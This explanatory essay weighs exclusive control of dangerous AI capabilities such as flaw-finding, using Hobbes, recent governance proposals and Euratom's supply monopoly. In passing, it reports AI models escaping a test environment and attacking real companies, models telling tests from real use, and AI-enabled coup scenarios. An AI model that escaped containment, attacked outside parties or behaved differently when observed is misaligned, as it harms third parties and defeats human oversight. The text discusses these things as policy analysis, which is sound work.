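# Exclusive control limited to the most dangerous AI capabilities

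## What a narrow monopoly is, and the argument for it

A narrow-mandate monopoly is one body's exclusive right to hold or use a short list of dangerous AI capabilities, with no authority beyond that list. The body, or *holder*, may be a state agency, an international organisation or a licensed company. Its *mandate* is the written statement of what it may control and for what purpose. A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could let its user, or the system itself, cause mass harm. Examples include designing pathogens and finding and exploiting software flaws at scale. The idea appeals mostly to people who dislike concentrated power but think a few tools are too dangerous to be widely available.

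The debate uses several terms from AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, use "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine its output. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. *Safeguards*, for AI, are the filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests. (In nuclear policy, the word means the accounting and inspection that detect diversion of material.) A *capability threshold* is the measured level of a capability at which extra restrictions begin. AI companies already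 use thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, typically as if-then commitments, under which a company adds specified protections once a model reaches a predefined level.

Suppose, for example, that thirty states create a Vulnerability Office by treaty. Only the Office may run a model that finds zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not know about. The Office searches widely used programs, reports each flaw to the maker, and runs searches on request for hospitals, banks and power companies. It has no authority over any other AI model and may not use a flaw against anyone. Its exclusive right expires after ten years unless the member states renew it.

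### Licences, bans and owning the whole industry

Under a shared licence, many bodies hold the same capability, provided each meets the conditions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom suggests that governments could have a small number of closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. If one provider turns a customer away, the customer can go to another. The equivalent for software would be a dozen vetted security firms, each running its own flaw-finding model. The Vulnerability Office has no competitors, so a hospital that it refuses cannot go to another provider.

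A narrow monopoly is a ban on everyone with one exemption, whereas a pure ban applies to everyone, including the government. Pure bans are rarer than they look, because some apparent bans contain an exemption. In a thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and asks what the United States might have done on learning this in the 1930s. His first suggestion is a ban on all research in nuclear physics "outside high-security government facilities", which would give the government a monopoly. The exemption in any narrow monopoly needs its own justification. For finding software flaws, the justification is obvious, because the same search that helps an attacker can show the software's maker what to repair. The justification is weaker for pathogen design, where it is less clear that anyone needs the capability, and a pure ban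 may be better.

Ownership of the whole AI industry would go much further than a narrow monopoly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings all work on artificial general intelligence (AI that would equal or surpass people at nearly every cognitive task) into one project under its direct control. The paper places this at the extreme end of the range of government involvement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership of the United States, its allies and private firms that might in time conduct most of the largest training runs, and concedes that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) discusses a single global project as a way to end the race between developers, but warns that the project might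 be worse than the race, because one entity could make its power permanent and no competitor would remain to check misuse. A narrow-mandate monopoly is meant to avoid that danger, since thousands of firms could go on building and selling AI while the Vulnerability Office did its one job.

### Hobbes's bargain, and a smaller one

The reasoning behind any such monopoly goes back to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or with allies. Nobody can therefore trust anyone else, and the most reasonable protection is to strike first and master as many people as possible. Even those who would gladly live within modest bounds have to do the same, since they could not survive long on defence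 alone. Promises do not help, because nothing compels anyone to keep them. Hobbes's solution, in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, is for everyone to agree with one another to confer "all their power and strength" on one man or assembly, which can then frighten each of them into keeping the peace.

The narrow version accepts the same diagnosis but proposes a smaller remedy. People give up only the most dangerous capabilities and keep their other powers, including the courts and armies they could use to discipline the holder. A forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, describes what the broader bargain could look like with AI: the United States and China jointly commandeer the AI supply chain to keep offensive capabilities from spreading. The post argues that this would make the world reasonably secure against the weapons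 but leave the rest of humanity subject to the whims of two governments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* proposes a "constrained AI Leviathan" between despotism and anarchy, and a narrow mandate is one attempt to specify the constraint.

Hobbes would have thought a monopoly limited to force was hopeless. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* he describes the essential rights of a sovereign as "incommunicable, and inseparable", since each is useless without the others. A ruler who gives away the army, for example, gains nothing by keeping the courts, because he can't enforce their judgments. But a sovereign can transfer the power to coin money, or the right to buy first in markets, and still protect his subjects. So even on Hobbes's account, some exclusive powers can safely be separated from the rest. Much of the dispute over a narrow AI monopoly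 is about whether control of a given capability can be separated from other powers, as coinage can, or depends on them, as command of the army does.

### The six premises

The argument for a narrow-mandate monopoly runs as follows.

1. Some AI capabilities could cause mass harm in the hands of any one of many holders.
2. These capabilities can be told apart from the rest of AI.
3. Control over them can stay confined to them.
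4. Holding them does not give general power over others.
5. No milder measure would do.
6. Access duties, time limits, outside review and exit can keep the holder in bounds.

If all six conditions are true of a capability, one body should have sole control of it. Each condition can fail separately, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

Bostrom gives the modern form of the first premise, that any one holder could cause mass harm. He supposes that a technology may let individuals or small groups destroy on a vast scale, and that some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use it even if they suffered greatly for it. Making people nicer on average would barely help. He roughly estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would require one of them, a thousand or a million. If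 the cases that end in catastrophe are spread evenly over three orders of magnitude in the number required, halving the number of destroyers removes only about a tenth of those cases. Over six orders, it removes about a twentieth.

Cutting the number of holders is more promising, as a toy calculation shows. If each of *n* holders independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand holders give a yearly risk of 63 per cent, and a single holder gives 0.1 per cent. The calculation somewhat overstates the case for monopoly, because it assumes that the sole holder is no more reckless than the average of the thousand and would do no more damage, even though nobody else could respond with the same capabilities.

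Bostrom regards it as an open question whether any such technology lies ahead, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. He also sets a very high bar, which is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. A model that finds software flaws might fall well short of that and still let one user shut down hospitals across a continent, so the case for the Vulnerability Office has to rest on a lower bar. If no single holder could do mass harm, or if defenders could repair flaws as fast as attackers found them, nothing would justify exclusive control, however well designed.

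A dangerous capability is harder to define in law than a dangerous material. Euratom, the European nuclear treaty organisation, could write a list of materials into law because inspectors can weigh a substance such as plutonium. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as reading, testing and repairing one, and general-purpose models acquire that skill along with their others. Bengio and colleagues note that some capabilities arise unexpectedly in training, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before release. If nobody can separate the dangerous capability from ordinary programming skill, the mandate will either cover one model while ordinary coding assistants do the same work outside it, or cover every model that is good at programming and leave the Vulnerability Office owning most frontier models.

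**Staying confined.** A narrow monopoly may widen even if its limits are clear, because a body with a duty tends to acquire whatever the duty requires. Hobbes made this a principle when he wrote that "whosoever has right to the end has right to the means". *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. Containing a catastrophically dangerous model after training would therefore mean restricting the hardware that could run it, which is much harder than restricting training. If someone stole the Vulnerability Office's weights, the Office could keep its exclusive right only by looking for copies on other people's machines. The 2026 restrictions on models from the AI company Anthropic raise the same difficulty. If confinement failed, voters and governments would have to judge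 the wider institution that the monopoly was likely to become, and the objections to owning the whole industry would apply to it.

**No general power.** Hobbes wrote that "the command of the militia" makes whoever has it sovereign without any further grant. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the related argument that a few people with exclusive access to superhuman weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence could use them to seize a state, for instance by hacking into military robots already in service. The scenario involves AI far more capable than the systems of spring 2025, and mostly several capabilities combined, whereas a narrow mandate would grant only one. But cyber offence is among them, and that is the capability the Vulnerability Office would hold. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities among several independent parties and avoiding a single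 centralised project "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". A defender of the narrow monopoly would hope that it fits this exception.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That is a fair demand. For a model that finds software flaws, the explanation can begin with the fact that the ministries, courts and newspapers that would do the correcting all run on software, which the model's holder could exploit. If the holder can coerce its overseers, the monopoly has recreated the danger its supporters wanted to avoid, even if its mandate is narrow.

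**No milder measure.** The toy calculation that favours monopoly over free access gives much weaker support for monopoly over limited licensing. If a dozen licensed firms replace the thousand holders, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the yearly risk falls from 63 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Going from twelve holders to one removes only 1.1 points more. That reduction may be worth having if the harm is mass death, but it may also be worth less than what users lose when they have no second provider. Real firms would not share one fixed and independent risk, and a defender of monopoly could argue that a dozen sets of weights are much easier to steal than one. That argument needs evidence about theft, which the general case for monopoly does not supply.

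Other measures are milder still, such as background checks on staff or better refusals in the models that the public uses. Bostrom thinks such targeted steps can give partial protection, and that closer screening might gain several years while a technology still needs rare skills or equipment. If a milder step would work about as well as the monopoly, the monopoly is unjustified, even if the capability is dangerous and the holder is harmless. A total ban takes more away from users but gives nobody exclusive power, so a monopoly is preferable to a ban only if the good uses are worth the risk of one holder.

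**Constraining the holder.** The last premise relies on four devices. An access duty obliges the holder to serve all who qualify on equal terms. A sunset clause ends the holder's power on a set date unless someone renews it. Outside reviewers check the holder's conduct. Exit lets users, member states or founders leave the arrangement or end it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that allied defenders will need "access to and independent control of" the capabilities that justify restriction, including flaw-finding. An access duty can give them access, but an exclusive right rules out independent control.

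Hobbes rejected such conditions altogether. He argued in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth* that rule by one judgment "for a limited time" fails because people return to war when the time is up. He also argued that subjects could not hold a sovereign to terms or withdraw from him, because if they accused him of breaking the terms and he denied it, there would be no judge above both to decide. The reply is that the Vulnerability Office is not a sovereign, since its member states keep their judges and police, who can enforce a treaty against it. If the controls prove weak but the Office has no power over those states, it becomes a familiar kind of bad monopoly, slow and high-handed with its users, but the members can still close it. The reply fails if the Office can break into the systems that the judges and police depend on, because it could then ignore the ten-year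 limit.

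## Who proposes exclusive control, and how much each proposal covers

None of the best-known proposals for exclusive control of AI would create a body as limited as the Vulnerability Office. Writers who want a single holder would usually give it control of all the most advanced models, or of whole companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the shortest list of dangers, but he would not give anyone exclusive control.

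### One laboratory for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed making a treaty body, MAGIC, the only institution in the world allowed to train AI with more than a set amount of computing power. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs, and would deny advanced chips to countries that did not join. MAGIC's researchers would look for safer ways to build AI in one secure facility. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best, and would stop if they could not prove a system safe.

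Hausenloy and colleagues propose a broad scope because a model's abilities can emerge unexpectedly, sometimes only after release. They conclude that checking finished models is too late, and that someone must watch the training and be able to abort it. They use computing power as a stand-in for danger because it is physical and easy to detect.

Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans or spot fraud, would stay outside the monopoly, as would general models below the threshold. But Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, so the monopoly would cover smaller and smaller training runs. MAGIC would be founded as a safety laboratory but could end up owning the most valuable technology in the world. It would start with scientific tools and, if those proved safe, move on to general systems able to automate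 a large fraction of economic tasks, with the members sharing the gains.

The proposal places few limits on MAGIC. MAGIC must put safety before capability and share the benefits fairly, but the proposal sets no end date and no procedure for leaving. Scientists' work would be compartmentalized, and they could go to prison for breaking their non-disclosure agreements. States could join the moratorium without access to the research, so many members would know little about what the laboratory was doing.

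### Monopoly as the last option left

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, turn to what they call an "International Monopoly" after finding fault with two alternatives. One is non-proliferation, in which a few powers keep a technology and deny it to others. This worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, partly because an extra warhead was worth little to a country that could already retaliate after any attack. If a more powerful AI system is always worth some extra risk, the few countries with the technology will keep racing, and excluding the others will not make anyone safe.

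The other alternative is to inspect everyone, including the great powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of great powers accepting limits on the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. When the great powers signed a ban on biological weapons, nuclear weapons already did the same job better, and the treaty has no provisions for verification. Inspection would be harder still for cyber weapons because, unlike artillery shells, they lose most of their value once a rival knows about them.

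If a single international body controlled the inputs to AI training, above all advanced chips, inspectors would no longer have to work out what each state was training, because nobody else could train anything comparable. The American Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 reached the same conclusion about atomic energy and proposed that an international authority control uranium from the mine onwards.

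The proposal covers "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could rapidly and irreversibly change part of the economy or society. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe nuclear weapons as "a deeply transformative but narrow technology" and expect frontier AI to be both deep and broad. An AI body with the powers once planned for controlling atomic energy would therefore control much more of ordinary life. People outside the monopoly could still write code and analyse data, as long as they could not build transformative AI without it.

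A monopoly on the most advanced AI would cover a great deal of harmless AI and still miss some dangerous capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues open with the example of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, and the software predicted that many were far more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not need the world's largest model to do this. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that worldwide verification will also be necessary if modest AI can help people make biological weapons.

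To restrain the monopoly, the paper suggests giving each major power a digital key, so that no training run could start without the consent of all of them. A cruder suggestion is to put the facility where any major power could bomb it. Bombing might stop a training run partway through, but it would not destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere. Emery-Xu and colleagues also worry that a group of states might take control of the body and exclude the rest, and conclude that it is too soon to choose between monopoly, inspection and non-proliferation.

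### A ban with no exempt laboratory

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would not trust even one developer to build AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. The researchers argue that nobody knows how to give such a system human values, and that an international body would not know either.

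Their draft agreement limits AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations used. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal for everyone, training between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and training below 10^22 would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could go on using existing models, and specialised applications such as self-driving cars would be explicitly exempt. The limit is low enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025 that took about four times the permitted maximum.

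The agreement also bans some research, because better methods would make any fixed limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the level at which monitoring begins. MAGIC's threshold would have to fall just as fast. Scher and colleagues want the research ban to be as narrow as possible but concede that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

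No government would possess the forbidden systems, but an executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that milder controls would fail. The ban would last until the danger had passed. One possible condition for lifting it is a globally monitored project to develop AI, so the ban could end in something much like MAGIC.

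### Airliners or nuclear weapons

The American debate intensified in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

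Under Amodei's plan, outside testers would examine large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release only for these risks, with protections against political favouritism. Companies would keep their models. He prefers to regulate dangers that have already appeared, because rules written too early tend to miss the important dangers. He thinks a company facing a rigid list of safety requirements could easily spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter.

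He says a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look more like weaponizable nuclear materials than airliners, and that stronger measures may then be necessary. He does not say that one body should own such systems. He doubts that AI can safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That right would be hard to reconcile with a state monopoly on the most dangerous capabilities if officials used those capabilities in the case.

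Amodei's list is narrow, but a decision to block would apply to a whole model. If the government blocked a model because it was too good at hacking, nobody could use it for translation or chemistry either, unless the company could filter out the dangerous requests.

In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, takes the nuclear comparison much further. He wrote just after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked real companies. He first reports Amodei's comparison as something that may be approaching. By the end he drops that condition and asks whether a technology that is comparable to nuclear weapons "in the words of the man building it" shouldn't also belong to the state.

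Daalder says he has no tidy prescription, but tentatively suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, because it has shown a commitment to regulation and safety. This would be a strange monopoly, since the EU would own Anthropic's harmless products along with its dangerous ones, while OpenAI and Google kept models of similar power. He also notes that states keep nuclear weapons to themselves but allow civilian nuclear work under licences and inspection, a precedent that suggests narrower control. The equivalent for AI would be state custody of the few weapon-like capabilities and licences for the rest.

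### Taking the whole industry

Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, but danger is only one of his reasons for nationalization. He also objects that a few very rich men control a technology that could take people's jobs and freedom. Nationalizing only the hacking models would not address that objection, so he wants the government to take over the companies. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he adds that the owners should get no compensation.

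Ackerman objects to numerical thresholds for harm. He says a draft bill that Anthropic supports would have regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and he reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product does not make smaller harms lawful. But any narrow mandate will need a similar number and will face the same accusation.

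*How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars in late 2025, proposes using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put military needs first in the civilian economy. Under the plan, when the AI companies ran out of money and asked for a bailout, the government could impose contract prices just short of confiscation or put the companies into receivership. Ackerman admits that the law may not allow outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, and a year later Congress let the power to requisition property lapse.

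The plan places almost no limits on the government as the new owner. Ackerman dislikes the industry's growing ties to the security state, yet in Forever Wars he imagines the military having operational control of the data centres. He trusts democratic politics to restrain the government, which would be hard if the government also ran the AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a partial version, in which a public fund would hold half the stock of the large AI companies and pay dividends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026). Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports that the government would also get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions. Sanders argues that the public has a claim because companies trained AI on its books, art and conversations. This argument doesn't depend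 on AI being dangerous, so it doesn't support a monopoly on dangerous capabilities.

### Control that arrives without a mandate

Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects states to take control of frontier AI whether or not anyone argues for it, just as they disarmed private armies and later absorbed tanks, missiles and supercomputers. In his account, the process begins when security officials reasonably ask whether someone could train the guardrails out of a model whose weights are released, or get around the filters if a company sells access to everyone. Companies can answer only that such things are unlikely or would take time. This does not satisfy intelligence officials, and each such answer gives them another reason for restrictions.

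According to Leicht, this was already happening in the summer of 2026, without any law. The administration told developers that it would like a say in security decisions, and they complied. Because this kind of control has no written limits, it can expand from one dangerous capability to others without anyone breaking a rule. He also thinks it could last, because AI depends on chips and large data centres that governments can control, and a state with the best AI can use it to watch for competitors.

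Leicht accepts that the security risks are real, and proposes dividing power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties. This would make abuse harder but wouldn't narrow the control, because several agencies can share power over all of frontier AI as easily as over part of it.

| Proposal | What is exclusive | Holder | What stays free | Limits on the holder |
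|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Training above a computing threshold | One treaty body | Specialised AI and smaller models | Safety first, shared benefits |
| International Monopoly, Emery-Xu and colleagues | Transformative AI | One international body | Coding, data analysis, lesser AI | Keys for major powers, exposed site |
| MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues | Nothing, since the ban covers everyone | Nobody | Existing models, specialised AI, small training runs | No holder; US–China council governs the ban |
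| Testing regime, Amodei | Power to block releases | US government | Models that pass; companies keep ownership | Four listed risks, rules against favouritism |
| EU purchase, Daalder | Anthropic and its technology | European Union | Rival companies | None specified |
| Nationalisation, Ackerman | The AI companies | US government | Little of the industry | Democratic politics |
| Divided state control, Leicht | Control of access to frontier AI | Several US institutions | Not settled | Each institution checks the others |

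### The case against any single controller

Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both outright public ownership and "soft" nationalisation through shares or profit-sharing. He argues that market competition between firms shows which ideas work, whereas a government that owned AI companies would have to decide which ones to support and which technical solutions to develop. He also argues that government control over information technology would threaten free speech. He prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

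Most of this argument is about owning an industry, and the Vulnerability Office would leave nearly all of the industry alone. But the point about discovery still applies within the Office's field. If only one body may use AI to search for software flaws, no rival can show that the body is doing the job badly.

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, agrees with Thierer about nationalisation but thinks Mythos has made pure laissez-faire untenable. He doubts that a government project could employ the foreign nationals who make up as much as half of the research staff at leading AI companies, or that taxpayers would provide hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres. He also rejects a single licensing body like the one that approves drugs, arguing that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied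 for one agency to grasp and that both the industry and its enemies would put political pressure on it. Instead he wants companies to disclose more about the gravest risks, federal experts to test models, and private organisations to verify the companies' safety claims.

Ball's worry about varied risks is a reason to give an agency one task, which favours the Vulnerability Office over a general AI regulator. His other objection is that models like Mythos are both weapons and the next big thing in software. This is more serious for the Office, because it raises doubt about whether flaw-finding can be separated from ordinary programming.

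## Euratom: public ownership of nuclear material in private hands

Enriched uranium is also both a commercial product and a possible weapon. In 1957, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which put the material under exclusive control without taking it away from the companies that use it. Euratom still exists alongside the European Union and shares its institutions. Its treaty divides the rights that normally come with ownership. The Community owns the material, companies hold and use it, and a public body called the Euratom Supply Agency has to sign the supply contracts.

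### Ownership, use and supply

Article 86 of the treaty makes *special fissile materials* (plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) the property of the Community. It does not cover natural uranium, which under ordinary national law belongs to whoever buys it. Article 87 gives states and companies an "unlimited right of use and consumption" over special fissile material that has properly come into their possession, but they must still accept inspection, obey health and safety rules and respect the Agency's rights.

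This leaves the Community, as owner, with very little. The treaty sets up an account that credits the Community with the value of the material and debits the company that has it. If the value later changes, the company bears the loss or keeps the gain, so in commercial terms it might as well be the owner. In 1979 Tony Benn, Britain's energy secretary, told Parliament he was anxious that the treaty might make all special fissile materials the property of the Agency, which would have "very serious consequences indeed", according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. Article 86 does nearly what he feared, though it makes the Community the owner rather than its Agency, but Article 87 removes most of the consequences.

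The supply chapter of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) deals separately with control over trade. Article 52 gives the Agency the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for ores, source materials (chiefly natural uranium) and special fissile materials, and Article 64 confirms this right for imports. The Agency also has a *right of option*, or right of first refusal, on these materials when they are produced inside the Community. Under Article 57, producers must offer their output to the Agency before they use, transfer or store it. If the Agency takes up the option, it becomes the owner of the material, unless the Community already owns it, in which case the Agency acquires only the right to use it.

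### One consignment, from contract to reactor

Suppose a Swedish power company wants to buy natural uranium from a Canadian mine. The company finds a seller and negotiates the price itself, but the contract is not valid until the Euratom Supply Agency signs it. Under the *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021), the parties have ten working days to submit the contract, and the Agency normally has another ten to decide. The power company owns the uranium once the mine delivers it.

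The company then sends the uranium to an enrichment plant in the Netherlands. It has to notify the Agency of this contract, but the Agency doesn't have to sign it, because Article 75 exempts processing when the material goes back to the customer. In 2006 the European Court of Justice confirmed that enrichment counts as processing, in a judgment reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006). When the plant enriches the uranium into special fissile material, the Community becomes its owner, though the uranium does not move and the Swedish company is still entitled to get it back.

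A manufacturer makes the uranium into fuel, again as a service, and the power company burns it without asking anyone's permission. Inspectors from the European Commission, the Community's executive, can visit to compare the fuel with the company's records. The reactor also produces plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel and also belongs to the Community. Article 62 leaves the plutonium in the company's possession. The company may store it with the Agency's authorisation or use it for its own needs, but can export it only through the Agency.

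| Stage | Who has the material | Who owns it | What the Agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of natural uranium | Power company, on delivery | Power company | Signs the contract |
| Enrichment | Enrichment plant | Power company, then the Community | Receives notice |
| Fuel in the reactor | Power company | The Community | Nothing |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | Power company | The Community | Authorises storage, handles exports |

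### Limits on the Agency

The Agency must give all users equal access. Article 52 prohibits practices that secure a privileged position for some users, and the Agency may not treat users differently because of what they plan to do with the material, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions. Article 61 requires the Agency to meet every order unless "legal or material obstacles" prevent it. If supplies fall short, it must generally divide them in proportion to the orders. Anyone affected by its use of these powers can complain to the Commission, which has a month to decide. The Commission also appoints the Agency's director general and can veto the Agency's decisions.

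Under Article 66, users may contract directly with suppliers outside the Community if the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessively high prices. This right lasts a year and can be extended. It is limited, because users must first persuade the Commission, which supervises the Agency, that one of these conditions is met. The Commission can also object to individual contracts.

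Even so, the Vulnerability Office could not offer its customers anything like Article 66, which works because there are uranium mines outside Europe. A successful monopoly on finding software flaws would leave no outside supplier.

The largest gap in the system concerns weapons. Article 84 exempts material from safeguards (accounting and inspection) while it is being specially processed for defence, and afterwards if the armed forces store it in a military establishment. Article 86 gives the Community ownership only of material subject to safeguards, so France's warheads are exempt from both safeguards and Community ownership. In 2005 the Court of Justice went further and ruled that military installations fall outside the treaty, according to the legal database InforMEA. The case concerned a military reactor in London that Britain planned to decommission.

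Even in civilian plants, inspectors acting under Article 77 check whether anyone has diverted material from the use its user declared, and the treaty does not require that use to be peaceful. States kept the decision about nuclear weapons for themselves, and they would probably want to do the same with AI. A treaty on flaw-finding models that exempted military and intelligence agencies would bind banks and hospitals but not the organisations with the most experience of breaking into computer systems.

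### Why France wanted the monopoly

Deschamps, in *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, describes the French delegation's public case for the monopoly during the negotiations of 1955 to 1957. The French argued that it was the best way to give everyone access without discrimination and to control how the material was used. They hoped it would give Europe influence in nuclear affairs comparable to that of the United States and the Soviet Union. Strict control was also a practical necessity, because without it the Americans would refuse to cooperate or would impose controls of their own.

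Deschamps thinks France's real aims were to stop Germany from building an independent nuclear industry and to get enough cheap material for its own plants. France's behaviour supports this reading. In December 1956 it asked for preferential supplies for ten years, even though it was arguing for a monopoly on the ground that everyone should have equal access. West Germany, which wanted to promote its own industry, objected.

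France replied that Community ownership and the monopoly were not negotiable, but it offered to let a state buy from a third country if Euratom's supplies were insufficient, too expensive, or on terms different from those of the world market. The first two exceptions survive, in altered form, in Article 66. The argument about ownership continued until the heads of government met in Paris in February 1957 and agreed that the Community would own only special fissile materials.

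The narrow scope of the Community's title was thus a political compromise, not based on an assessment of which materials were dangerous enough to need public ownership. The scope happened to be sensible, since enriched uranium and plutonium are much closer to being usable in a bomb than ore is. Governments negotiating over AI would also have companies to protect, and a country with a leading developer might favour a monopoly that slowed its rivals while calling it a safety measure.

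### The monopoly in practice

The Agency began work in June 1960. Its first rules date from the same year, and a 1975 revision added a simplified procedure for certain contracts (Euratom Supply Agency, 2022). Under the current version of that procedure, users choose their suppliers and negotiate freely, and the Agency examines the resulting contract and signs it or refuses. The Agency can suspend the procedure and balance supply and demand centrally if it finds that regular supplies are in danger. For most purposes, its exclusive right to conclude contracts has therefore become a right to approve contracts that others have negotiated.

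Member states did not always respect even that. According to InforMEA, France stopped telling the Agency about its dealings in enriched uranium and plutonium in 1965. France had fought for the monopoly, but it now claimed that the supply chapter had lapsed after seven years.

The right of option did little to help Empresa Nacional de Urânio (ENU), a Portuguese mining company. Portugal had no nuclear power stations, so ENU had to export all its uranium. Electricité de France had been buying about 73 per cent of ENU's output but decided against further long-term contracts, and open-market prices didn't cover ENU's costs. In 1987 and 1988 ENU asked the Agency to use its option on 350 tonnes of uranium concentrate. The Agency replied that the problem was serious and tried to persuade European utilities to take the uranium, but none did. ENU complained that the utilities were buying freely abroad.

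In *Empresa Nacional de Urânio SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), the European Court of Justice treated the Agency's years of inaction as an implied refusal. It found that the Commission had broken the treaty by failing to decide on ENU's complaint within a month. The ruling entitled ENU to an answer but did not oblige anyone to buy the uranium. A list of judgments published by the Euratom Supply Agency shows that the company was still in court in 1997, more than nine years after its first request.

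The other important dispute began in November 1993, when Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, a German nuclear operator, submitted to the Agency a contract to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels. The price was low and the contract did not name the country of origin. When the Agency asked, the seller said the uranium would come from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, and probably from Russia. In January 1994 the Agency signed the contract on condition that none of the uranium came from the CIS.

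Lippe-Ems argued that the Agency's role was "quasi notarial", so it had to sign any contract that met the formal requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) rejected this, saying that the simplified procedure made contracting easier for users but left the Agency's exclusive right intact. It also held that the Agency could refuse an order that would give one user a privileged position, which the treaty forbids. European policy at the time was to keep these countries' share of supplies at about 20 to 25 per cent, so the utilities could not all buy as much of the cheap uranium as they liked. The equal-access rule therefore became a reason to stop a customer from buying cheap uranium it had found.

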